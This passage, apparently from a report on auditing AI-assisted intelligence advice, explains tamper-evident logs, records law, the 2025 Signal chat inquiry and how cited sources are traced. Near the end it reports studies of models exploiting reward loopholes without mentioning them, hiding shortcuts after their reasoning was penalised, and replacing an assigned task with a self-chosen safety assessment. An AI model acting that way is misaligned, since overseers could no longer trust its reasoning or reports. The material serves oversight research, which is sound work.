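People have the strongest reason to alter a log when the advice in it has gone wrong. Suppose that in late August, just before the admiral's inquiry into the port note, the engineer who maintains the naval desk's tool edits the log for 14 July. The engineer changes the shipping database entry from "No reply after ten seconds" to "No relevant arrivals". The edit hides the tool's fault and makes the analyst seem to have had the shipping data. A tamper-evident log can let someone else detect the edit, although it can't prevent it.

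### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

Tamper-evident logs rely on cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that change whenever the text does. A hash function, H, computes a hash from a text of any length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Nobody has publicly found two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

In a hash chain, the software hashes each new entry *eᵢ* together with the hash of the entry before it:

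*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *eᵢ*)

Here ‖ means joining the two pieces end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every entry up to that point.

The port log has twelve entries, and the database query is the fourth. An auditor checks the log by recomputing every hash from the start and comparing the results with the stored ones. The codes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

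| Entry | Event | Hash stored on 14 July | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Search | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 4 | Tool call | 90ab | d2f4 |
| 5 | Model run | 3e77 | 58c0 |
| 12 | Recipients | b615 | 04da |

The mismatch starts at entry 4, so the auditor knows where to look. If an old backup has "No reply after ten seconds", hashing that version gives 90ab again, which confirms the original wording.

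The engineer could also replace the stored hash of entry 4, but then entry 5's hash would no longer match. To hide the edit, the engineer has to replace all nine hashes from entry 4 to entry 12, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second. The new chain is then consistent, and only someone who kept one of the nine original hashes can expose the edit.

In 1991, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta published the idea of linking hashes to prove when a document existed. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey developed tamper-evident computer logs later that decade. In simulated tests of the Agent Flight Recorder, Bindschaedler and colleagues detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. That result follows from the mathematics, so the tests mainly confirm that the code works.

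### Checking one entry without reading the rest

A plain hash chain is awkward for secret material. An auditor needs all eight later entries to check entry 4 against the final hash, and might need nearly every entry in a log of a million.

Ralph Merkle's hash tree, from 1979, solves this problem. The software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until one hash, the root, remains. To check entry 4 of the port log, the auditor needs the entry itself and four hashes: those of entry 3, of the pair 1–2, of the group 5–8 and of the group 9–12. The auditor combines them in order and compares the result with the root. Someone could guess a short neighbouring entry such as "Approved" by hashing likely texts, so the software should add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it.

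These four hashes are called an inclusion proof, and the proof grows slowly as the log gets longer. A tree for a million entries has 20 levels of pairing, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so the proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Doubling the log to two million entries adds one more hash.

Certificate Transparency uses such trees in its public logs of the certificates with which websites prove their identity. According to *Right to History* (2026), it protects billions of certificates. A secret service could use the same mathematics, but it couldn't open its log to the public.

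### What an unbroken chain leaves open

An entry in a valid chain can still be false. If an approver clicks "sources checked" without opening one, the chain will preserve that false entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues also concede that once an intruder controls the machine that writes the log, nobody can trust new entries, although the older ones remain protected.

An event that nobody logged leaves no gap in the chain of entries. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) distinguishes integrity (nobody has changed the entries) from completeness (every event has an entry). Zhao proves, for an explicit model of an audit, that an auditor can't support a claim such as "every external action is logged" without a second record that the agent doesn't write. Even with two records, an action that bypassed both would go unnoticed.

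Whoever holds the log may also have rewritten the whole of it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that checks what AI agents may do, acknowledges that if an administrator rewrites the system's whole log, outsiders can detect this only by checking it against a copy of the hash held elsewhere. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about any log that an organisation runs entirely by itself, since outsiders still have to trust the organisation.

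### Outside witnesses, automatic capture and separated duties

Regularly giving the latest hash to an outside witness guards against a rewritten chain. Haber and Stornetta's company began printing its hashes in *The New York Times* in the 1990s. Bindschaedler and colleagues put theirs on a public blockchain for $2.30 per 100,000 events. They consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly when two organisations can't agree on a neutral party in advance, and think write-once storage is enough for internal audits.

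On a classified network, even sending out 32 bytes is difficult, because a security officer can't distinguish a genuine hash from 32 bytes of encrypted secrets. A witness with a security clearance, such as the inspector general's office or another agency, is a better choice. Somebody could print the hash's 64 characters each evening and take them to the inspector general's safe. The printout from 14 July would then reveal the engineer's edit in August, but not an edit made on the afternoon of 14 July, before the printing. More frequent copies would shorten the time in which an edit could go undetected.

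To prevent missing entries, software at a point that every request must pass writes the log automatically, so neither the analyst nor the AI agent can leave anything out. An auditor then compares this log with one from a different system. In the port case, the shipping database's own log might record a query from the naval desk at 09:12:15 and show that no reply went out, which would contradict the edited entry. Closed networks make automatic capture easier because they have fewer exits, but analysts can still use a phone, a printout or an unconnected laptop.

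Separating duties means that the people who run the AI tool can't administer its log, and that an agent doesn't keep the only record of its own approvals. In Zhao's hypothetical case, an agent's log contains a user's confirmation for an email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of it. The auditor can conclude that the email broke the firm's policy, even though the agent's log looked fine. Separating duties is harder in intelligence agencies, because few people hold the right clearances and one contractor may run both the tool and its log. After Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator's access, took large numbers of documents in 2013, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said it would require two people for certain administrative tasks. The same rule would suit changes to a log.

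### The Signal group chat of March 2025

None of these measures helps when officials discuss the advice outside the recorded systems. Before US forces attacked the Houthi movement in Yemen on 15 March 2025, Vice President JD Vance, the secretaries of state and defence, the heads of national intelligence and the CIA, and others discussed the operation in a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The national security adviser had added the editor of *The Atlantic* to the group by mistake. According to the transcript that the magazine published, Vance argued for delaying the strikes by a month, a dissent that the public knows about only because of the adviser's mistake.

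The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) investigated Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's part in the Signal chat. Federal law gives officials 20 days to forward a copy of any official record on a private account to an official one. WBHM's *Judge orders government to preserve Signal messages about Houthi military strike* reported that images in *The Atlantic* show the chat was set to delete messages after a week. When staff took screenshots of Hegseth's phone on 27 March, many messages were gone. The inspector general found that Hegseth and his office broke the records law, and that Hegseth also broke the Pentagon's rules on personal phones and unapproved apps.

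The investigators had trouble getting even the surviving evidence. Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement. The department refused to hand over the phone. It also refused to share a fuller transcript it had from the White House, saying it hadn't created the transcript. The investigators had to rely on the magazine's version. A Pentagon lawyer questioned that version's accuracy but didn't provide any documents.

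The official channel left much better evidence. Central Command, which ran the operation, had emailed the strike plan to Hegseth's office on the secret network at 20:54 the evening before. Hegseth's message in the chat repeated a phrase from that email, "We are currently clean on OPSEC" (operational security), and gave strike times that differed from those in Central Command's next email, sent an hour before the attack. These details let the inspector general establish which email the message came from. Such tracing requires at least one end of the exchange to be on a system that keeps records.

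Eight officials told investigators that Hegseth had created several Signal groups in which members allegedly discussed official business, according to News From The States. A companion report, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), reviewed seven earlier inquiries into unapproved messaging and found that 22 of their 48 recommendations were still open. Some staff had used such apps because they thought them secure, and others because their offices weren't equipped for remote work. The report recommends easy-to-use official tools that comply with record-keeping rules, and the Pentagon's information office conceded that its current tools don't fully meet commands' need to message allies. Providing such tools seems a better remedy than reminding staff of the rules again, which the department had already done repeatedly.

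In June 2025, a judge called for Trump officials' surviving Signal messages to be preserved but didn't order the government to recover deleted ones, according to OPB's *Federal judge declines to order Trump officials to recover deleted Signal messages* (2025). The parties ended the case in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Cabinet, Nonprofit End Suit Aiming to Recover Signal Chat* (2026).

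### Which AI records the law protects

The Federal Records Act requires US agencies to document their decisions and forbids them to destroy records without an approved schedule. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued in August 2026, explains how this applies to AI. Using an AI tool doesn't in itself create a record, but a prompt or an answer probably becomes one if staff save it in an agency system and use it for official business, for instance by relying on it for a decision or circulating it. An audit trail becomes a record only when the agency uses it, for example in an investigation.

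The port answer would probably qualify, because the analyst used it in a note that went to two other organisations. But an agency may destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to produce a later record, as soon as the later record exists. If the service treated the answer as intermediary, it could delete the answer as soon as note 212 went out at 10:20 that morning. ICD 206's one-year rule for changeable sources would prevent this only if the analyst had cited the AI answer as a source.

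Under the guidance, search results that nobody acts on are probably not records. In the port case, that could exclude the retrieved text of Report E, about the navy's yearly exercise, which never made it into the note. The guidance therefore gives the least protection to the material an investigator needs most when advice has left something out. This is reasonable for office work, where nobody wants to archive every draft email, but intelligence services need a stricter rule of their own. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025) is stricter, instructing those who run AI systems to retain all prompts and AI-generated content as official records.

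Different rules apply in the White House, where much of the advice ends up. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* explains that the Presidential Records Act of 1978 made presidential records the property of the United States. On 1 April, the Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026) advised that the act is unconstitutional. In May, a federal court ordered the White House Office, the National Security Council and the president's advisers to comply with it, according to the American Historical Association (2026), one of the plaintiffs. Under the order, they may not send official messages on disappearing-message apps without copying an official account. The case has since gone to an appeals court, and Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reported that the judges pressed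 the government's lawyer to say where the president's power over these records ends. If the government wins, the law may no longer protect a prompt that a National Security Council aide types while preparing advice for the president.

Britain's Public Records Act 1958 requires departments to select records worth keeping permanently and look after them, but it doesn't oblige officials to create records. Departments normally transfer the selected records to the National Archives after 20 years, though the intelligence agencies can get permission to hold theirs for longer. Cabinet Office guidance from 2023 tells officials to copy significant government business from apps such as WhatsApp into official systems. Australia's Archives Act 1983 covers records in any electronic form, so it can extend to prompts. It makes unauthorised destruction an offence, but it lets agencies discard low-value material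 as "normal administrative practice", which leaves roughly the same gap as the American intermediary category.

### Logs across classification levels

A log normally takes the classification of its most highly classified entry. The port log contains a newspaper article, satellite reporting and an intercepted order, so the whole log might be top secret. The admiral's investigators at fleet headquarters might then not be allowed to open it.

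The Agent Flight Recorder's design suggests a way around this. It encrypts the contents of each entry with its own key and stores them separately. It builds the chain and tree from short records that contain only hashes and basic details such as the time and the tool. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys and can verify those entries without being able to read the others. Officials would still have to check whether the basic details are secret, since a burst of queries to a shipping database at 3 a.m. may be revealing.

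Ojewale and colleagues propose signed pointers to link logs held by different organisations. The intelligence service would give headquarters a reference to its log entry, a hash and a few fields that are safe to share, and headquarters would attach them to its own record. An inquiry with access to both logs could then link the two records.

Encryption also allows material to be deleted without breaking the chain. The aiAuthZ system erases an entry's encrypted contents after a set period, keeps its hash and the outcome of the decision, and logs the erasure. If a service erases the contents too early, however, an inquiry can prove that the entry existed but can't learn what it contained. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore advise the parties to agree separately on who stores the contents and when they must disclose them.

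A sensible arrangement would let analysts see their own log entries, managers see the entries behind any product they approve, and inspectors general see everything. Ojewale and colleagues suggest also logging exports of the log, to record who inspected which evidence. Without that record, a manager could go through a dissenting analyst's searches undetected.

### The case against full logs

A complete log of AI queries would be valuable to a foreign spy, because it would show what a service wants to know, what it doubts and which sources it trusts. In 2024, the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon broke into American phone companies and copied some of the information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. Kurtz and Krawiecka list the group among state hackers who exploit poorly managed machine accounts, and a log store depends on such accounts. Separate keys, expiry dates and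 pointers to archived documents instead of copies all reduce what one break-in can reveal, but they don't remove the risk. That risk is a good argument against keeping everything readable in one place for decades, but a weaker one against logging itself, since the secret documents are already on the same networks.

Staff may also object that a log kept to explain advice will be used to watch them. The National Archives' guidance includes a case in which a security department uses an AI audit trail to investigate an employee suspected of misusing resources. American intelligence staff already have little privacy on classified networks, because policy has required agencies to monitor activity there since 2012. But prompts are more revealing than a list of opened files, because they can show what a person was thinking. Agencies could reasonably bar managers from using prompts in routine performance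 reviews and require a stated reason for each search of a named person's entries.

The objection that logging discourages frank advice is harder to answer. An analyst who knows that an inquiry may read every prompt might avoid asking a naive question or exploring whether the minister's favourite policy is failing. Officials might also move the real discussion to a phone call or a chat. The earlier Pentagon inquiries don't show how often this happens, because the reasons they give for using unapproved apps are mostly practical. A record can also protect people who speak frankly. Brian Jones's written reservations about the 2002 British dossier later proved that a specialist had objected in time. But Jones chose to write that memo, whereas an automatic log also captures half-formed thoughts that nobody meant as advice.

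A service could keep every query that feeds into a product, along with all its results, including those the analyst passed over, for as long as it keeps the product. It could seal exploratory queries and erase them after a year or so unless an inquiry opened first. The service would lose some evidence, particularly about ideas an analyst considered and dropped, but analysts would have less reason to do their thinking on an unrecorded phone.

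## Tracing a recommendation to its sources

The port answer of 14 July, "It is likely (70%) that the navy is preparing the port to support a blockade", cited four reports. Each citation raises three questions. Does the report support the statement? Did it influence the answer? Is it reliable, and independent of the other reports? Report D, the newspaper article about the harbour closure, shows how the answers can differ. It supports the claim that fishing boats may not enter the port. But the model may have taken that claim from Report C, the translated notice. The article doesn't confirm the claim either, because it only repeats the notice.

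### How often cited sources support the text

Researchers use two measures to assess whether citations support the statements in a text. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a citation whose cited sources support them. If a machine-written note contains ten factual sentences that need citations, eight have one citation each, and six of those citations support their sentences, precision is 6/8, or 75 per cent, and recall is 6/10, or 60 per cent. A system can raise its precision by citing only the easiest statements, so a supplier's single figure for "citation accuracy" is hard to interpret.

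Most published measurements cover "deep research" systems, whose AI agents search the web and write long reports with citations. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) tested such systems on 100 PhD-level tasks, and *ReportBench* (2025) had them write surveys of academic literature. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three leading open-source systems.

| Test | System | Measure | Result |
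|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepResearch Bench* | Claude with web search | Citations that support the claim | 94% |
| *DeepResearch Bench* | OpenAI Deep Research | Citations that support the claim | 78% |
| *ReportBench* | OpenAI Deep Research | Cited statements that match their source | 79% |
| *ReportBench* | Gemini Deep Research | Cited statements that match their source | 73% |
| Hirsch and colleagues, 50 tasks | Nvidia AI-Q | Precision | 88% |
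| Hirsch and colleagues, 50 tasks | Nvidia AI-Q | Recall | 65% |
| Hirsch and colleagues, 20 tasks | MS-Agent | Recall | 29% |
| Hirsch and colleagues, 20 tasks | TrajectoryKit | Recall | 7% |

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another test in which the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality on 100 tasks from real use of the search service Perplexity.

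The tests used different tasks and automatic judges, so small differences between their results mean little. Hirsch and colleagues used a small language model as the judge, and its judgements matched people's on 76 per cent of 50 sentences. The tests also cover the public web instead of intelligence archives, and suppliers have since replaced the models behind the 2025 figures. Even if 94 per cent of citations supported the text, a report with 50 citations would contain about three that didn't.

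Hirsch and colleagues also traced each unsupported sentence in a final report back through the agents until they found one whose output didn't follow from its input. In AI-Q, 85 per cent of the errors started with the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the final report. Most were missing or incomplete citations, but about three in ten were inventions. Agents that extracted passages from one document at a time made few mistakes (4 per cent of AI-Q's extracts), while AI-Q's agents that merged several documents made errors in well over half of the sentences tested. When the researchers gave the orchestrator the original extracts instead of other agents' notes, precision rose from 88 to 94 per cent and recall from 65 to 70. An intelligence service could trace errors this way, but only if its log contains what every agent received and produced.

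A citation can also look sound because it leads to a summary instead of the original source. Some systems shorten documents before the model reads them, and the model then cites the summaries. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the term "attribution laundering" for treating agreement with such a summary as support from the original. In one setup, citations had a precision of 0.86 when an automatic checker compared them with the summaries, but only 0.12 when it compared them with the source text. ICD 206's preference for the most original usable source would rule out such citations, but a hurried analyst may not notice that the link opens a summary.

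### Whether the model used what it cites

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, define a citation as faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. A model asked for the capital of Germany could produce "Berlin" from its training and then cite any retrieved passage that mentions Berlin. The researchers call this post-rationalisation. If the passage happens to say that Berlin is the capital, the reader sees the same text as when the citation is faithful.

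Researchers tested whether planted words could change which sources a language model cites. They had Command R+ answer questions from Wikipedia passages, copied a few words of each answer into a passage it hadn't cited, and ran the model again. It cited the altered passage in 57 per cent of cases when the passage was relevant to the question, and in 12 per cent when the researchers had picked the passage at random.

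*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a smaller model and better controls. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still available to it. The citation switched in this way for 9 to 15 per cent of statements on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3 per cent on a set based on web pages.

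They also show how such a test can mislead. After they planted words in certain passages, the model cited those passages 79 to 90 per cent of the time, but its answers had already cited all of them for a different sentence before the words were planted. The 57 per cent from 2024 and the 15 per cent from 2026 come from different models and scoring rules, so they don't show that the problem is shrinking.

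Training a model to give correct answers doesn't seem to help. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other developers had built from the same model by rewarding right answers. The agents' rates were about the same as the original model's, and one was slightly worse, though the test could reliably detect only a change of about seven percentage points or more. The model has 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones, so the rate for the tools that analysts use could be quite different. In the port case, the risk is that a report sharing a few words with the judgement is cited instead of the one that should be.

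### Taking a report away and running the model again

An investigator can test influence more directly by removing a document from the model's input, running the model again and measuring how much the answer changes. Researchers usually measure the change in the probability of the original wording. For a response *R*, a question *Q* and a set of documents *C*, the influence of document *i* is:

log *p*(*R* | *Q*, *C*) − log *p*(*R* | *Q*, *C* without *i*)

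The port tool produces a percentage, so the investigator can compare percentages across sets of reports. Suppose the service still has the original model. The investigator runs it 50 times on each set and averages the results, because a single rerun might differ by chance. Every set includes E and F, the two retrieved reports that the answer didn't cite.

| Reports in the input | Average likelihood | Change |
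|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 70% | |
| Without B | 67% | −3 points |
| Without C | 66% | −4 points |
| Without B and C | 35% | −35 points |

Removing either B or C alone changes the estimate little, but removing both halves the 70 per cent estimate and lowers the judgement from "likely" to "unlikely" on the ICD 203 scale. The investigator reads the reports to find out why. B contains the fuel order and C the harbour notice, but both also include a comment from the same informant, a clerk in the port office, that the navy is planning a blockade. Removing only one report therefore leaves the clerk's claim in the other.

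One copy of the clerk's claim raises the likelihood from 35 per cent to 66 or 67. A second copy adds no new evidence, so the model's 70 per cent is roughly right for one informant. If B and C had come from two independent informants, Bayes' rule would give about 88 per cent. (B alone multiplies the odds by 3.6 and C alone by 3.8, and applying both to the starting odds of 35 to 65 gives about 7.3 to 1.) But nothing on the screen showed that there was only one informant, and an admiral who sees two reports agree may well become more confident than the note justifies.

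Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, found the same effect in real documents. They gave four models sets of six pages in which a fact appeared more than once. When they hid only the officially marked location, 76 to 94 per cent of the correct answers stayed correct. When they hid every known copy, only 20 to 53 per cent did. For roughly half of the correct answers, hiding one location would not have shown that the answer depended on the fact. Each model had only 25 to 32 correct answers, and the researchers deliberately chose pages with copies.

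Copies are common even without such selection. The same researchers found them for about a fifth of the questions in a standard test of long documents, and for over half of those about financial reports. Intelligence archives may well have more, since agencies summarise and forward each other's reporting. If two passages state the same fact, no number of reruns with one, the other or both removed can establish which one the model used.

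### What removal costs

Removing documents one at a time takes one run per document, plus one with everything in place. That is seven runs for the six passages in the port case, but 1,001 for an agent that read a thousand passages. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) made this more than 300 times faster on two open models by reusing calculations that the runs share, testing whole paragraphs before individual sentences, and using a smaller model from the same family in place of the large one. These shortcuts are fine for flagging doubtful citations in daily work. An inquiry should be more careful about using the smaller model, because it didn't produce the advice. The software also approximates removal one document at a time, so it would miss the clerk.

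Testing every combination of documents would find the clerk, but the number of combinations doubles with each document, from 64 for six documents to 1,024 for ten. One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a document's effect over every possible order of adding the documents. Report B adds 31 points when C is absent (from 35 to 66) and 3 when C is present (from 67 to 70), so its Shapley value, considering only B and C, is the average of 17. C's is 18, and the two add up to the full 35. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) suggests sampling about ten runs per document when there are too many combinations to test.

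*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses fewer runs. It removes random sets of sentences, records how probable the original answer remains each time, and fits a simple formula that gives each sentence a weight. In one example, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences because only a few mattered. The formula adds the weights, so it can't express "either B or C is enough" and splits the credit between them. Yuan and colleagues ran this method on their pages and found that a passage with a copy elsewhere received about a third of the usual score.

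Other methods avoid most of the reruns. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a small predictor once, using the model's attention weights, to estimate how removing a source would change any new answer. *MaxShapley* (2025) handles overlap between sources by crediting each key point in an answer to its best supporting source before computing Shapley values. But it scores how well the sources support the answer, so it can't show that the model relied on them.

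If a service records where its reports come from, the investigator can use a method that takes less computation than any of these. They can remove everything that originated with the clerk at once, then everything from the satellite, and so on, with one set of runs for each origin. Software can't yet group the documents reliably by itself. The automatic copy-finder that Yuan and colleagues built found 55 per cent of the pages with copies, and about a third of its flags were wrong.

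### Circular reporting

The clerk's claim is an example of circular reporting, in which one source's claim reaches an analyst through several channels and each seems to confirm the others. Intelligence services were dealing with this problem long before they had AI. For example, two agencies may describe the same informant under different codenames, and the analyst who reads both reports isn't allowed to know that they share a source.

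Removing reports from the model's input can show that two of them may share an origin, but it can't confirm this. If removing either report alone barely changes the recommendation but removing both changes it a lot, that suggests the model could get much the same information from either. Two independent informants who agreed could produce the same pattern, and their agreement would be valuable. Only the collection records can show whether the reports came from one origin or two. A small team with access to informants' identities could mark reports as sharing an origin without revealing the informant, and the search tool could then display "two reports, one origin".

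AI creates new ways for the same problem to arise. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a study for Britain's Alan Turing Institute, that uncertainty compounds when one model's output becomes another's input. Suppose the service files briefing note 212 in its archive. In August, another analyst asks about the port, and the tool retrieves the note and cites it as a fifth report pointing to a blockade. The clerk's claim now appears three times. To prevent this, the archive would have to mark machine-written text and list its original sources, and the tool would have to count those sources.

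### Judgements that come from training

Sometimes no document in the input explains the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that a removal test should then attribute the statement to no source. An investigator can check for this in the port answer by removing all six reports. If the model still produced 30 per cent, most of the 35 per cent that remained without B and C would have come from the model's training, or from an analyst's question that already mentioned a blockade.

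Researchers have two main ways of tracing an output further back, into the training data. The first estimates influence. Training a large model again without a certain text is far too expensive, so researchers estimate what would happen if the text had counted slightly more. For a training text *z*, with error *L*, and an output measure *f*, the estimate is:

influence(*z*) = −∇*f* ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

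Here ∇*L*(*z*) describes how the text pushes on the model's parameters, *H* describes how strongly the rest of training resists that push, and ∇*f* describes how the output responds to a change in the parameters. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic approximated this influence for models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They found that influence was usually spread over many texts, and that it could fall to nearly zero if the order of two key phrases was reversed.

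The second way is to search the training data for the recommendation's wording. The Allen Institute for AI's tool OLMoTrace (2025) does this for the institute's own open models, searching trillions of words within seconds. Its developers warn that a match doesn't mean the matching text caused the output.

Neither method would help much with the port answer. Both need the training data, which commercial suppliers seldom share. Even with full access, they would probably return thousands of books and articles about navies, and an analyst could not assess any of them as a source for what this navy was doing in July. It is more useful for a service to check whether the documents supplied support a judgement and, if they do not, to treat it as an unsourced assumption.

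### Whether written reasoning reveals the cause

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an investigator would naturally read that first. Researchers test whether this reasoning can be trusted by adding a hint to a question, such as a note that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint influenced it, and its reasoning should mention the hint.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether models mention hints that have changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25 per cent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned a high score for a wrong answer. The models learned to use the loophole almost every time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it in fewer than 2 per cent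 of cases.

Later results are better but uneven. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports on 12 reasoning models and 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. On average, the models acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of cases, with a range from 40 to 90 per cent. A second scoring method gave an average of 83 per cent, so the result depends partly on who judges whether a passing reference counts as acknowledgement.

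Training can also make written reasoning less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning too. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had already reported a similar effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). When they deliberately penalised reasoning that mentioned cheating, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. An intelligence service that plans to rely on written reasoning should ask its supplier whether training has rewarded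 or penalised it.

A model's reasoning can look responsible and still hide the fact that the model has changed its task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a test of whether models stick to the sources they receive. Claude and GPT-4o departed from the sources in similar ways but wrote different kinds of reasoning. Claude's read like a sensible safety assessment, and a reader would have to compare it with the original instruction to see that the assessment had replaced the assigned task.

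Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of what a model considered than of what it ignored. If the port tool's reasoning included a statement that Report E described a yearly exercise and that this year's activity looked different, the investigator would have a good lead and could test it by removing E. If the reasoning never mentioned E, it might still have lowered the estimate.

### What sourcing rules ask of a human analyst

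People can't reliably explain their own reasoning either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None of them gave its position as the reason. Intelligence analysts often write the endnotes after reaching a judgement, and may cite the report that best supports it instead of the one that persuaded them. Under ICD 206, analysts are supposed to cite the sources a judgement depends on. A reviewer can't check this by having an analyst forget a report and start again, but can run a model again without the report.

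Another advantage of human analysts is that they can explain in an interview why they distrusted a report, and remember that a colleague had doubts about the clerk. They also risk their reputation if they invent a reason. They know that readers will treat an endnote as a claim about what they relied on, whereas a model can generate a citation simply because its instructions require one after every sentence.

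The rule against mixing reported facts with judgements is also hard for a machine to follow. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, gives the example of a surveillance team that watches a suspected spy drive through red lights and go the wrong way down a one-way street. A tool that summarises this as "drove evasively" has added an interpretation. It should list the observed facts, label the interpretation as such, and cite a source for the claim that people trying to shake off surveillance typically drive this way. The port answer breaks the same rule. The satellite images show mine-laying ships, but "preparing the port to support a blockade" interprets what the ships are for, and the four citations at the end of the sentence don't distinguish the observation from the interpretation.

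A better answer would have attached a source to each part, for example: "Mine-laying ships are at new berths (A). The navy has ordered fuel (B) and closed the harbour to fishing boats (C). One informant, whom both B and C quote, says a blockade is planned." The analyst could then have seen within seconds that the word "blockade" came from one person.

### Telling the reader that AI was used

A minister who receives an assessment may also want to know whether AI helped to produce it. NGA has a standard label for products made without human involvement, and ICD 505 calls for agencies to give notice of data that AI produced or substantially influenced. Most assessments fall between fully human and fully automated, because software did part of the work, such as translating a source, ranking search results or suggesting a sentence.

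Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ commissioned the study by Hughes and colleagues to find out when and how to tell senior decision-makers about this. The researchers consulted 30 people, mainly analysts and officials, in interviews and focus groups. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a threat to an election, using invented results from an AI system for classifying data.

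The officials examined the AI results much more closely than they would normally examine other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They were willing to open an investigation based on AI results, but wanted other sources to confirm them before taking high-stakes action. Participants with technical expertise led the discussion, while one who said "I know so little about AI" felt unable to decide.

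Participants in the study generally agreed that most final products need only a statement that AI was used, because the analyst remains responsible for weighing the tool's error rates. Hughes and colleagues recommend formal guidance on when to include this statement, and don't think every use needs one. Mentioning a minor use could overload busy readers, or lead them to give the AI result too much weight and discard other evidence. Disclosure matters more when an error in the AI output could invalidate the assessment. By that standard, the embassy assessment needed a statement because its main judgement depended on a machine's translation of "ten days", but an assessment wouldn't need one just because a program had sorted the analyst's inbox.

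The study recommends presenting the details in layers. The main text should be clear to readers without a technical background, an annex should describe the system's performance and limits for anyone who asks, and experts should offer short briefings before important decisions. Analysts would see all the error rates and reduce them to two ratings, one for the model's accuracy and one for its past consistency. They would then combine these into a single "statistical confidence" that informs the ordinary wording of the assessment.

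That last step could hide the information the reader most needs. A translation system that is right 98 per cent of the time will have a high confidence rating, and the minister won't learn that the whole judgement depends on one unchecked phrase. The evidence for the officials' preferences is also limited, since it comes from one observed exercise, held before language models were common in government. The researchers expected officials to ask for less assurance as they became used to AI.

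A general label such as "AI was used in this product" gives the reader nothing to act on, and people will stop noticing it once it appears on every page. A useful label identifies which judgement depends on AI and what has not been checked. On the embassy assessment, it could have read, "The two-month estimate relies on a machine translation that no linguist has reviewed," and the minister could then have asked for a linguist to review it.

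## Human review and sign-off

A linguist who signs a corrected translation of the embassy call has presumably listened to it. An investigator can infer much less from most approvals. The port log shows that the head of the naval desk approved note 212 about 24 minutes after the analyst's last edit. The head may have spent that time reading all six reports or sitting in a meeting, and the log has no entry for the head opening any of the reports.

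A signature is evidence of judgement only if the signer is less likely to approve bad advice than good advice. Suppose 2 per cent of a tool's recommendations are wrong. If a reviewer signs everything, 2 per cent of the signed recommendations are also wrong, and the signatures show only that someone was present. A reviewer who stops 60 per cent of the wrong recommendations and passes all the right ones cuts that share to about 0.8 per cent. Both reviewers' signatures look the same, so an agency needs another way to tell which kind of reviewer it has.

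### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to open the sources that a judgement depends on, and enough competence to understand them. If the head of the naval desk can't read the language of the harbour notice, more time won't help them check Report C. Training can improve at least some narrow skills. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes an experiment in which 32 intelligence analysts made 2,544 judgements about images and became better at telling real images from AI-generated ones after training.

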